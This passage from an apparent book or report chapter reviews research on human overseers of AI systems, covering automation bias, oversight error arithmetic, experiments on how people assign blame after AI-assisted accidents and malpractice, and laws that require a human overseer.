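No one has established how many accidents Uber's drivers prevented, but a company can't safely decide how many overseers it needs without some estimate. When Uber removed the second person from each car, it reasoned that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person. It didn't account for the second person's other work, such as watching the road and noticing when the driver looked away.

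## Experiments on whether overseers catch a machine's errors

Researchers can use experiments to count the corrections that accident records leave out. They know which of the machine's outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can measure how many errors people catch and how often people reject a correct output.

An overseer's job determines what counts as success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals. In handover, the overseer takes control when the machine fails, as the pilots of Air France 447 had to do. In error detection, the overseer identifies wrong outputs and overrides them, which was the lieutenant's task in the ten-second battery. In synergy, the most demanding goal, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

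### Losing track of the machine

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and to report the rare jumps of twice the usual length. Within about half an hour they were missing noticeably more of these. Someone watching a reliable machine has much the same task, and her attention will tend to drift even if she wants to do well.

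Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. One of those tasks is taking over in an emergency, which needs more skill than normal operation. But operators who seldom control the process by hand lose that skill. They also lose track of what the process is doing, because people learn this largely by controlling it.

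Later researchers called this understanding "situation awareness". In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, some people let an automated system make navigation decisions for them. When it failed, they took longer to decide for themselves than people who had been working without it.

Experts can lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

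### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and errors of omission, such as a radiologist overlooking a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

A person who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so the error isn't always automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter measure, in which researchers record a person's own judgement, then show the machine's output, and count only the correct judgements that the person abandons.

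Some of the largest effects come from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. But the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without advice.

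NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none. Training and the choice of whether to consult ChatGPT therefore didn't remove the risk of being misled, though part of the gap may come from the other group benefiting from good advice.

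In a military experiment, wrong advice had a much smaller effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

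In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

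Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The civilians answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, classifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Both groups could look at the aircraft for themselves, unlike the lieutenant, who had only a red symbol. The experiment didn't test errors of omission.

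In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that they believed came from an AI system, and they corrected fewer of the wrong labels when each correction required extra effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

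### Rejecting right advice

Overseers can also cause harm by rejecting correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Doctors seem to reject good advice, or fail to use it, quite often. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. These physicians did not score significantly higher than those with only conventional resources, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, later trials have found larger benefits for physicians, perhaps because of training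 or better ways of working with the model.

Kahn and colleagues report an even higher rate of rejection in the West Point experiment, where both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and they count 516 such trials for the cadets. The cadets received AI advice in about 44 per cent of their 1,180 easy trials, or roughly 519 trials, so the 516 appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and had no reason to change her answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

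Overseers' rejection of a machine's advice is most worrying when it follows their own prejudices. Researchers at the European Commission asked about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), participants were equally likely to follow either system. The fair system did reduce gender bias, which suggests that correcting the software did more good than adding an overseer. In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the advice, but were more willing to accept it when it suited their own preferences, for instance by favouring candidates like themselves.

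### When oversight improves results

The best evidence that a person and an algorithm can work well together comes from child protection. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random subset of the 4,681 reports, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of removal to foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

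Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the teams investigated no more families overall and didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they spent less effort searching through a family's history and could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed.

Unlike the lieutenant, these workers had information that the algorithm lacked, discussed each case with colleagues, and did not have to accept the score. But the trial compared teams with and without an algorithm, so it directly shows that the algorithm improved human decisions. Grimon and Mills also conclude that the workers improved on the algorithm, but this is an estimate, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone.

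Experiments that test people alone, AI alone, and people with AI usually give a less encouraging result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

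The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

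Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. The child-protection trial is consistent with this. If they are right, human overseers may often be poor at catching errors, because organisations often automate tasks that machines do better than people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but still did 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and the margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so we can't conclude that the shortfall has grown.

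The update does change the findings on what helps. In 2024, only three experiments had given people and machines separate parts of a task, too few to show a clear benefit. In 2026, dividing the work was associated with better results than people alone, and with better results than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations from the AI, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were now associated with a larger improvement over people alone. These associations may not be causal, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The results also depend on AI agents, which found the papers and extracted the numbers with only small checks by the researchers.

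An AI's explanations may help people who can check them but mislead others. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, from HealthManagement.org, describes an experiment in which radiologists did best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step. But Digital Health Insights reports a study of skin images in which confident AI explanations easily swayed people without medical training.

Warnings about particular outputs are another promising approach. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than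 the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them evidence from outside ChatGPT, but it would help little with errors that all the models share.

### Ten thousand outputs

Whether an overseer reduces errors depends on how many she catches, how many she creates and how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1 per cent wrong. An overseer reviews them all, catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones.

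She corrects 60 of the 100 errors and leaves 40. But she also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, which creates 198 new errors. There are now 238 errors instead of 100, even though she catches most of the machine's mistakes and leaves 98 per cent of its correct decisions alone. Other figures give different results:

| Machine wrong | Overseer catches | Overseer wrongly overturns | Errors without her | Errors left | Errors created | Errors with her |
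|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 100 | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |

The overseer reduces the total number of errors when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs she catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs she overturns. With the original catch and overturn rates, the machine must be wrong more than about 3.2 per cent of the time for her to reduce the total. If it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, she adds errors at the original overturn rate even if she catches every wrong output. With the original catch rate, she has to overturn fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the correct outputs to reduce the total.

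A simple total treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the machine's errors are missed cancers and the overseer's are unnecessary follow-up scans, preventing 60 missed cancers may justify 198 extra scans. She does more good than harm only if a missed cancer is more than 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

She could also review fewer decisions. Suppose the software can pick out 500 doubtful decisions that contain 60 of the 100 errors. At the same rates, she would correct 36 of those errors, miss 24, and create about 9 new ones among the other 440 decisions. With the 40 errors she never sees, that leaves about 73, fewer than if the machine worked alone or she reviewed everything. However, the software may assign high confidence scores to its worst mistakes, and she would then never review them.

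The calculation also assumes that her catch rate stays the same as the machine improves, but research on vigilance and automation bias suggests it would fall.

### What the experiments leave out

Most experiments contain far more errors than an overseer would meet at work. In the mammogram experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the traffic-light trial, half the cases contained errors. Someone who meets an error every few minutes has reason to stay suspicious, so these experiments may overestimate how reliably people catch errors at work.

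The lack of real stakes may bias the results the other way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no personal interest in the task. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker among experts who did a task from their own jobs, and all four studies that found none tested such experts.

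*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found that the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed if it had been wrong.

Short experiments are also weak evidence of how overseers perform over the long term. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while an overseer may do the same job for years. In that time, she might learn where the machine is weak, or stop checking after it has been right many times. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 estimates don't cover lasting effects on skill.

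Experiments also usually lack pressure from an employer, such as a supervisor who sets a quota or asks participants to justify each override. Kahn and colleagues note that an army could instruct soldiers in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who then followed bad advice would be obeying the procedure, whatever her own tendency to trust machines. Researchers could vary the quota or the paperwork to study this pressure, but volunteers who can leave at any time will never feel quite the same pressure as employees who may lose their jobs.

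Employers could fill some of these gaps by testing overseers at work. Many airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screener notices. This measures performance under normal workload and fatigue, although seeing more threats may also keep screeners more alert.

### Blame for an error that the overseer missed

Suppose the overseer of the 10,000 decisions misses an error and someone dies. A lawyer can argue that she was careless by showing that the error was visible on her screen and that she catches most errors of this kind. But if trained colleagues with the same screen and time also catch 60 per cent, this one miss doesn't show that she did the job worse than they would have. Her employer should have expected about 40 errors to get past anyone in her position.

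An overseer doesn't deserve full blame for an error she could not reasonably have caught. This follows from the control condition for responsibility, since a duty to stop errors doesn't give her the power to stop them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concludes from the research that people can't reliably perform the oversight that such policies require.

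An employer that knows the catch rate is in a similar position to the brewery with the bursting bottles, because it chose to rely on an overseer who would miss about 40 errors. Never having measured the rate is a poor excuse, because the employer could have planted some errors and counted how many the overseer caught.

Average results don't excuse every overseer, however. The most experienced radiologists rated 46 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, so resisting bad advice was difficult but possible. A radiologist who looked carefully and was misled deserves little or no blame, but one who approved the suggestion without opening the image deserves much more, unless her employer gave her no time to open it. Both could have the same error rate, so an inquiry would need to find out what each of them did.

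The excuse is also weaker for some failures than for others. Attention fades during long monitoring whether or not a person wants it to. But a manager who rejects a sound recommendation because she prefers applicants of her own nationality has the information and authority to decide correctly. If she knows she is doing this, she is to blame for the result, no matter how many other managers would have done the same.

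## Experiments on whom people blame

Two overseers who miss the same error may deserve different amounts of blame, and either may get more or less than she deserves. Researchers have run experiments on whom people blame when they hear about an accident, whether jurors would hold an overseer liable for it, and how responsible overseers themselves feel. The answers can differ, because a juror might find a doctor liable without thinking badly of her, and the doctor might feel guilty whatever the jury decides.

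### Drivers and their automated cars

The best-known experiments on observers concern cars like the one in Tempe. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), Americans read about an imaginary crash that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could take over. Either could be a person or a machine. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how blameworthy each driver was and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death. When a driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company that designed it.

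In some versions the primary driver correctly stayed on course, and the secondary driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated the driver who swerved about 60 points higher than the other one, whether it was a person or a machine. In other versions the car was heading for the pedestrian and neither driver swerved. Both had now failed in the same way, but participants rated the person higher than the machine. The size of that difference varied a great deal across the five studies:

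| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | An imitation newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | An imitation newspaper article | 2.6 |

Only the fifth study used a nationally representative sample, so it is the best guide to what the American public thinks. Its difference of 2.6 points is statistically significant but small. For comparison, a machine that had made no mistake still received about 19 points in the first study. The result for dilemmas is less secure than the others because an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reported no difference between people and machines in the dilemma study, which then had 586 participants.

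The machine also received less blame when a person was present. In the second study, a machine that failed to swerve received 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and 59.5 when a person was supposed to be watching. Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too weakly to faulty software, and that juries may be too lenient with carmakers. They suggest that governments should set safety standards instead of relying on lawsuits.

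A more charitable explanation for the drop from 75.6 to 59.5 is that a company selling a car with no backup driver has arguably taken a bigger risk, so it might deserve more blame. The first study partly addresses this, because one of its cars had a machine as the backup. The driving machine got 68.0 points in that car and 57.2 when the backup was a person. But if one company made both machines, it failed twice, and participants could reasonably have held that against it. Neither comparison proves that people are biased in favour of machines.

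Peng Liu and Yong Du reported the reverse in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), where people blamed automation more harshly than a person for a comparable part in a crash. The experiments on cars therefore give some support to Elish's idea that a human operator draws blame away from the machine, but they don't show that this happens reliably.

### The nurse, the designers and the board

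Cars involve two obvious candidates for blame, the driver and the manufacturer, but hospitals involve more. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which participants read about a patient who died after AI software misjudged how urgently the patient needed treatment. Participants rated the responsibility of the software, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

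The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared a nurse in, on and out of the loop. Participants rated her very similarly when she was in or on the loop, but very differently when she was out of it. The abstract doesn't state the direction of this difference, but its phrase "perceived importance of operational proximity" implies that people blamed her more when she was in or on the loop.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the hospital met two conditions for meaningful human control. The software had to respond to the reasons that people in charge would consider decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to someone who understood it. When the hospital didn't meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but didn't hold the nurse any less responsible.

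This could be correct, since both the nurse and the designers may be to blame. But a badly designed system may leave the nurse unable to recognise a wrong classification, which would give her an excuse that the participants ignored. The lieutenant in the ten-second battery could be treated similarly. If an inquiry exposed the ministry's failures, people might blame the ministry too but still blame her.

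Surveys also find that people most often name the professional closest to the decision. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, asked who was responsible for an incorrect diagnosis made with AI. Respondents could name more than one party, and 77.4 per cent named the clinician, 49.5 per cent the developer and 28.3 per cent the institution. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, surveys show that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. Physicians have an interest in that answer, but they may also know better than their patients how little control they have over the software.

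### Handing a harmful choice to a machine

The nurse didn't choose to use the software, but a manager who did might hope that people would put some of the blame for the results on the machine. Economists first studied this kind of delegation between people. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player either divide some money or pass the decision to a second player. The people who received the least could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the second player chose an unfair division, they mostly punished that player rather than the one who had passed on the decision.

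In a laboratory experiment described in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than by delegating it to another person. We might expect the opposite, because a machine has no earnings to lose, which leaves only the person who delegated to it to punish. If the same is true at work, a manager who expects a decision to hurt people has a reason to automate it.

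Delegation may also make people more willing to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. People cheated far more often when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as maximising profit, than when they reported the rolls themselves. The experiment measured cheating, not blame, but it suggests that giving a machine a vague instruction feels less like lying.

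The effect seems to reverse for hospitals. In two studies by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when something went wrong with AI involved than when only a physician was involved, according to the University of Cambridge. The results may differ because Feier's participants judged an individual, while Choi and Kim's judged an organisation that owed its patients care. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, so it is still unclear when delegating to a machine protects a person or organisation from blame.

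Choi and Kim also found that people reacted less negatively when physicians seemed to work actively with the AI instead of just relying on it. This could encourage hospitals to give doctors a real part in decisions. It could also encourage them to put a doctor's name on the machine's decisions for appearances, because the hospital gets less of the blame if patients believe the doctor was involved.

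### Mock juries and the doctor who disagreed

In the mock-jury studies, ordinary people imagine that they are jurors in a malpractice case. The defendant in all the recent studies is a doctor, so they can show whether using AI helps or harms the doctor's defence. They can't show whether jurors would rather make the software company pay, and they don't measure how much compensation jurors would award.

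Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, led by Michael Bernstein. A radiologist had missed a problem that harmed the patient, either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. For the brain scan, the results included these:

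| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clear results were wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

Some of the increase in the last row is reasonable. A radiologist who receives a warning has more reason to look again than one who doesn't, so she has less excuse for missing the problem. She has a better excuse if the AI often raises false alarms. If 90 of every 100 scans it flags are normal, a radiologist who looks carefully and dismisses a flag will usually be right, but jurors only hear about the time she was wrong. Bernstein suspects that people think AI "gets everything perfect", and he found that information about its error rates made them more sympathetic to radiologists.

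The same team then tested whether it matters when the radiologist examines the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 new participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she examined it before seeing the result and again afterwards. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient in the first version, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) in the second.

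These are individual opinions, but a jury has to reach a verdict together. The side that starts with more jurors usually wins. If we picked juries of 12 at random from people like these participants, a majority would start on the patient's side in about 94 per cent of juries after one reading, and in about 47 per cent after two. A difference of 22 percentage points in individual opinions could therefore become a much bigger difference in verdicts. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses, who might tell them how often radiologists miss such bleeding or how often the AI is wrong.

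The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleeding both times, and the patient suffered the same harm. The experiment didn't test participants' reasons, but they may have thought that she had taken more care, or that forming her own opinion first showed she wasn't ignoring the AI out of laziness. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist's defence when the AI misses the problem too.

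The hospital would have to pay for the extra readings. But the alternative also has drawbacks, which Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described to Penn State. If disagreeing with the AI is legally dangerous, radiologists have a reason to go along with it even when they think it is wrong, and patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests.

### Following advice that turns out badly

In the radiology cases the AI had found what the doctor missed. Other experiments cover doctors who follow an AI's advice and harm the patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first, with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats it with 1,202 Americans and adds 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The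 physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

Everyone read about Ella, who has ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. Ella is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, so a higher number is better for the doctor:

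| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard (rejected) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard (accepted) | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07, but its other statistics fit 6.07.)

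Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose were judged more favourably than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected that advice also departed from standard care, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Among Americans, matching the AI's recommendation improved a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose improved it by 0.29 points whatever the AI had recommended. For this group, the AI's recommendation mattered at least as much as standard medical practice.

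German physicians rated a doctor who gave the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it. The AI's recommendation made almost no difference to how German laypeople rated her. The physicians worked at four academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues note that court experts may have more specialised knowledge and more legal experience.

The differences are modest, and even the lowest average is above 4, the midpoint of the scale. A juror who gives 5 instead of 6 might still return the same verdict. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the Americans who took part, because they didn't finish the survey or failed attention checks. They had announced these rules in advance, but the remaining participants were probably more patient than average.

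The two lines of research suggest that a doctor is legally safer if she agrees with the machine. Jurors were much more likely to find against a radiologist who had overruled a correct warning, and somewhat more forgiving of a doctor who had taken advice that ended badly. A hospital that employs a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes needs her to disagree with it sometimes. If she expects a jury to judge her more harshly for wrongly disagreeing than for wrongly agreeing, she has a reason to stop looking for its mistakes. This would add a legal motive to the automation bias that other experiments have found.

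### How responsible overseers feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people about a failure of their own, whereas observers and jurors judge someone else. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Partway through each flight, a sound announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

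An AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe. It left six, four, two or only one for the overseer to choose from, depending on the group. The researchers had programmed it to be perfectly accurate, so the right action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, though some looked plausible. The overseers then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

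People with only one action to select felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. They chose faster and made the right choice more often. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt or how well they decided.

The group's accuracy is little evidence of how well human oversight works. Its members could go wrong only by rejecting the single right action or failing to choose in time, so their good results were due mainly to the AI. In a real system, the AI would sometimes leave the overseer only a wrong action, which would put the overseer almost in the lieutenant's position.

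Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, provided that the overseers still have a meaningful choice. They warn that this might tempt designers to offer sham choices, such as one sensible action and one absurd one. People in the other three groups also made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so they had probably crashed more drones before they answered the questions. Some of them may have felt more responsible because of those earlier crashes, rather than because they had more choice in the last flight.

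The paper is also inconsistent on two points. According to the abstract, people's judgments of the AI's responsibility didn't change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. The results section also lists 22, 11, 6 and 11 rejections of every available action in the one-, two-, four- and six-action groups, a total of 50. The total in the discussion is 44, which is the sum without the four-action group. Rejections were very rare on either count, and neither error affects the main finding.

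Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so by the control condition nobody was responsible for it. The overseers with only one action came closest to recognising this. Those with more actions felt more responsible, although they had no more power to save the drone. An employer could exploit this by giving overseers several options that make no difference, and the overseers might then accept the blame without complaint.

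Some doctors accept responsibility for AI tools they know they don't control. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, one participant said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also said they were ultimately responsible, but pointed out that they don't decide how the systems are designed or how they work. One wished developers would share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

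These doctors were describing their professional duty in general, whereas the drone overseers had just watched a crash. A doctor can sincerely say that she answers for every diagnosis and still feel, after a particular death, that she had no chance of preventing it. People can also feel terrible about harm that wasn't their fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt nothing, but we would also try to persuade him that he wasn't to blame.

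### Blame and the responsibility gap

Participants in these experiments seem to have rarely had trouble finding someone to blame. This fits Danaher's prediction that people will look for culprits when machines cause harm. The results don't refute the claim that sometimes no one deserves blame, because the person blamed most often can still have a complete excuse.

Asking participants to rate how blameworthy each driver is encourages them to blame someone, because they may assume that somebody must be at fault. In the crash experiments, participants gave some blame to the passengers of fully automated cars and to the makers of ordinary cars, although neither had been driving. The 2018 version of the paper suggests that people may think passengers accept some responsibility by getting into the car. Participants may also just avoid the ends of a scale, in which case someone who gives everybody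 20 points may mean that nobody is to blame.

It is even harder to know what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who do so may want to punish the machine, the company behind it, or neither. We can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish it. Participants gave similar ratings to the car and its manufacturer, so they may have been thinking of the company when they rated the car. If so, their ratings don't conflict with Sparrow's claim that punishing a machine makes no sense.

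The stories also leave out what makes responsibility gaps difficult. Matthias was concerned with harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled, but participants in the crash experiments read about two drivers who could each have saved the pedestrian by swerving. The radiologist could examine the scan herself. To test intuitions about a real gap, researchers would have to describe a harm that occurred even though everyone took proper care, and let participants answer that nobody was to blame. Philosophers appeal to intuitions about such cases, so it would matter if most people still blamed someone after thinking it over, though we would also need to know whether they had a reason or only wanted someone to blame.

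A short story in an experiment also states as fact what people argue about for years after a real accident. Participants learn at once that both drivers made a mistake, whereas people who followed the Tempe crash saw the video of the driver long before the NTSB published its full account of the software. Participants may therefore blame the driver less than the public did. Jurors hear far more evidence about both sides than participants do, as the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did before it divided the responsibility between the driver and the carmaker.

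## Laws and policies that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often require a human overseer without stating what they expect her to achieve. When something goes wrong, such laws give jurors and the public little help in judging whether she failed or whether anyone could have succeeded.

### What 41 policies require

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and collected manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial kinds of American software. One kind predicts whether criminal defendants will offend again. The other, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, scores reports of child neglect in a Pennsylvania county. He then sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasised most:

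| Approach | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Documents on the two kinds of software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The 20 laws and bills on "solely" automated decisions vary in strength. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Most of the 20 let a person demand that a human review the decision afterwards. Under policies that emphasise discretion, a person remains free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's system has a high impact. Policies that require "meaningful" human input are meant to rule out reviewers who are there only for show.

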